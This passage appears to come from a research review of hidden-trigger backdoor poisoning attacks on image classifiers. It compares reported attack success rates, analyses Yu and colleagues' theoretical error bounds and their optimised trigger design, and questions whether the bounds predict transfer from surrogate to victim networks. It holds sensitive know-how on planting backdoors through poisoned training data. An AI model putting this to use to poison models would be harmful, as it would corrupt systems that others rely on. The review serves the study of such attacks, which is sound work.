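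Hidden-trigger attacks did much better in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. With a VGG9 surrogate and the 16/255 limit, feature matching reached 75% on ResNet-18 and 80% on VGG16, whereas Souri and colleagues had measured 3.50% on ResNet-18. Sleeper Agent reached 61% on VGG16 and either 61% or 70% on ResNet-18, as two tables disagree. But Yu and colleagues had replaced the visible patch, which breaks the limit, with a faint pattern over the whole image, computed so that a nine-layer network would give it similar features. Their trigger was therefore optimised rather than hand-picked, and an optimised trigger can carry over through shared features. They also list 95% for feature matching under its own settings, which is hard to reconcile with Souri and colleagues' result unless those victims kept the attacker's feature extractor.

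### Error bounds that ignore how the victim trains

Yu and colleagues derived two upper limits on a victim model's errors that hold for any network of a given width and depth, however it was trained.

The first concerns clean images. If N is the number of training images, m the number of classes, W and D the network's width and depth, and α the poisoned share of the target class, then with high probability

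clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × training error + terms that shrink as N grows.

The multiplier is 4.2 when 10% of the class is poisoned and 6 when half is. It grows without limit as the poisoned fraction α approaches 1, because the proof relies on the clean images that remain in the target class. This agrees with the damage Turner and colleagues saw when they poisoned a whole class.

The bound says little about a real dataset. One of the shrinking terms is proportional to

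√(mW²D² / (N(1 − α)²)).

This is about 16 for a modest network of width 100 and depth 10, trained on CIFAR-10 with α at 10%. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not limit the error unless the unstated constant in front is very small.

The second bound limits how often triggered images escape the target class. It compares the victim F with a network G trained on clean data, and depends on three conditions:

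- G has low average confidence, c, in the correct label of triggered target-class images.
- Triggers made for other classes resemble those made for the target class. A ratio λ measures this and equals 1 when the triggers have the same distribution.
- The difference between F's and G's confidence in the target class is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for an image that carries it. The average discrepancy is s.

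With high probability, the share of triggered images that escape is then at most a constant times

λ × [(L + R)/α + √(ln(1/q)/(Nα)) + c + s + (λ − 1)/λ],

where L is the victim's average loss on the poisoned training set, R measures how flexible networks of that size are, and q is the main part of the chance that the bound fails.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose "bird" is the target and makes up a tenth of the data. The victim gives triggered birds an average confidence of 0.98, and the clean network gives them 0.05. The difference of 0.93 must be due to the poisons. Let s, the average discrepancy over all images, be 0.01. Since birds are a tenth of the images, their average discrepancy could be as large as 0.10, so the average difference for their triggers alone is at least 0.83. If trucks, ships and the other classes have the same triggers as birds, this bound holds for all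 triggers. Adding the images back can lower the difference by another 0.01, so the victim's average confidence in "bird" for triggered images is at least 0.82. A triggered image can be classified as something else only if that confidence is at most 0.5, so this can happen to at most 36% of them.

### The trigger built from the bounds

Yu and colleagues designed their trigger to meet all three conditions. Most of the trigger is an adversarial perturbation that pushes the image away from its correct class. One corner holds a shortcut pattern that is similar from image to image. The label-consistent attack also combines a perturbation with a fixed pattern, but it perturbs only the training images. Yu and colleagues' attack perturbs the test image as well, which weakens the truck's features so the shortcut can override them more easily. The perturbation therefore has to carry over from surrogate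 to victim during both training and testing.

For CIFAR-10, the perturbation came from a VGG9 that was adversarially trained on half of the victim's training set. The same triggers had success rates of 93% on ResNet-18, 91% on VGG16 and 90% on WRN-34-10, a deeper and wider residual network. No victim shared the surrogate's architecture, so the transfer gap can't be calculated from these rates, but the attack worked no better on VGG16, the victim most similar to the surrogate. At 8/255, however, where the rates were further from 100%, the rate on VGG16 was 15 points higher with 500 poisons (48% against 33%) and 4 points higher with 1,000.

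The attack also worked across architectures on two datasets with more classes. Poisons from a VGG16 reached 92% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and poisons from a ResNet-34 reached 82% on a WRN-34-10 trained on 100 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. In both cases the attacker altered 0.8% of the training set, which is 80% of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 1% of the training set but only 10% of the target class. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger made for one dataset does not work on another, and give CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as an example.

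Yu and colleagues report no ASR on clean victims, but its average can be worked out from another of their tests. They ran the attack with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, and their method for making the trigger does not use the target label. A clean victim assigns each triggered image to only one class, so its ASRs for the ten targets must average 10%. They describe the poisoned victims' ASRs as quite uniform across the targets. If all ten are close to the 93% and 91% measured for airplanes, the learned response averages about 80 percentage points on both architectures. This is the best evidence that an optimised trigger works on an unfamiliar architecture mainly because the victim learns it. The same reasoning does not apply to the *NARCISSUS* trigger, because the attacker computes it for one particular target.

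Yu and colleagues also tested victim models on the trigger without a photograph. With 300 poisons at 8/255, a ResNet-18 classified only 14% of triggered photographs as airplanes, barely above the floor, but it did so for 80% of triggers shown alone and 93% of triggers on a plain grey background. They conclude that the victim had learned the trigger but still classified the image by the photograph when the photograph's features were stronger. A victim with a low ASR can therefore still respond to a stronger trigger. The test needs a control, though, because a plain grey image looks a little like sky, and a clean network might also classify it as an airplane.

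Yang and colleagues re-tested the attack with smaller budgets and a ResNet-18 surrogate that matched the victim. On CIFAR-10, with 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255, the ASR was 10.18%, or 11.67% with the test trigger magnified 1.5 times. The victim may not have learned the trigger at all, since a perturbation that pushes every image out of its own class in no particular direction would send about one in nine to any given class. On the eight-class face task, the ASR was 47.82% at the original strength and 47.69% with magnification. A learned response usually grows with magnification, so the trigger may have most of this effect on a clean victim too. On 100 ImageNet classes, the ASR was only 1.37%, even with 40% of the target class poisoned and a bound of 16/255.

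### Whether the bounds predict transfer

Neither bound includes the surrogate. The first condition requires the trigger to lower the confidence of G, a clean network with the victim's width and depth, but an attacker can check this only on the surrogate. Yu and colleagues do not derive that the effect carries over to G. They assume it, based on the known transferability of adversarial examples. Their measurements support the assumption for two architectures, since their trigger raised the loss to 6.53 on a clean ResNet-18 and 7.21 on a clean VGG16.

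The condition on the difference between F and G is harder to check because it involves the victim model. Yu and colleagues show that a shortcut trigger satisfies it if the difference between the two networks responds to simple features in a particular way. They prove that linear functions and certain increasing functions of linear functions respond this way, but they do not prove it for deep networks.

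Yu and colleagues' proof also requires any two triggers to differ by less than 1 in l2 norm. At a bound of 16/255, two triggers can differ by up to 32/255 in one colour value. If they differ by that much in 64 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the norm already exceeds 1. The adversarial part of their trigger covers most of the image and changes with the picture, and they write that it is difficult to make similar. Their trigger therefore almost certainly breaks the condition, yet it works. The per-image perturbations at 32/255 also varied widely between images, and they still reached 80% on ResNet-18. The proof's conditions guarantee a backdoor, but an attack can succeed without meeting them.

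The bounds depend on architecture only through width, depth and how flexible networks of that size are. They would give similar limits for a convolutional network and a transformer of the same size, though Yang and colleagues found that the two kinds learn the same trigger very differently. The bounds also omit the order in which a network learns natural features and triggers, and Yu and colleagues leave bounds that include the training process to future work. To predict transfer, a theory would need a quantity that the attacker can measure on the surrogate and that limits the error on a different victim.
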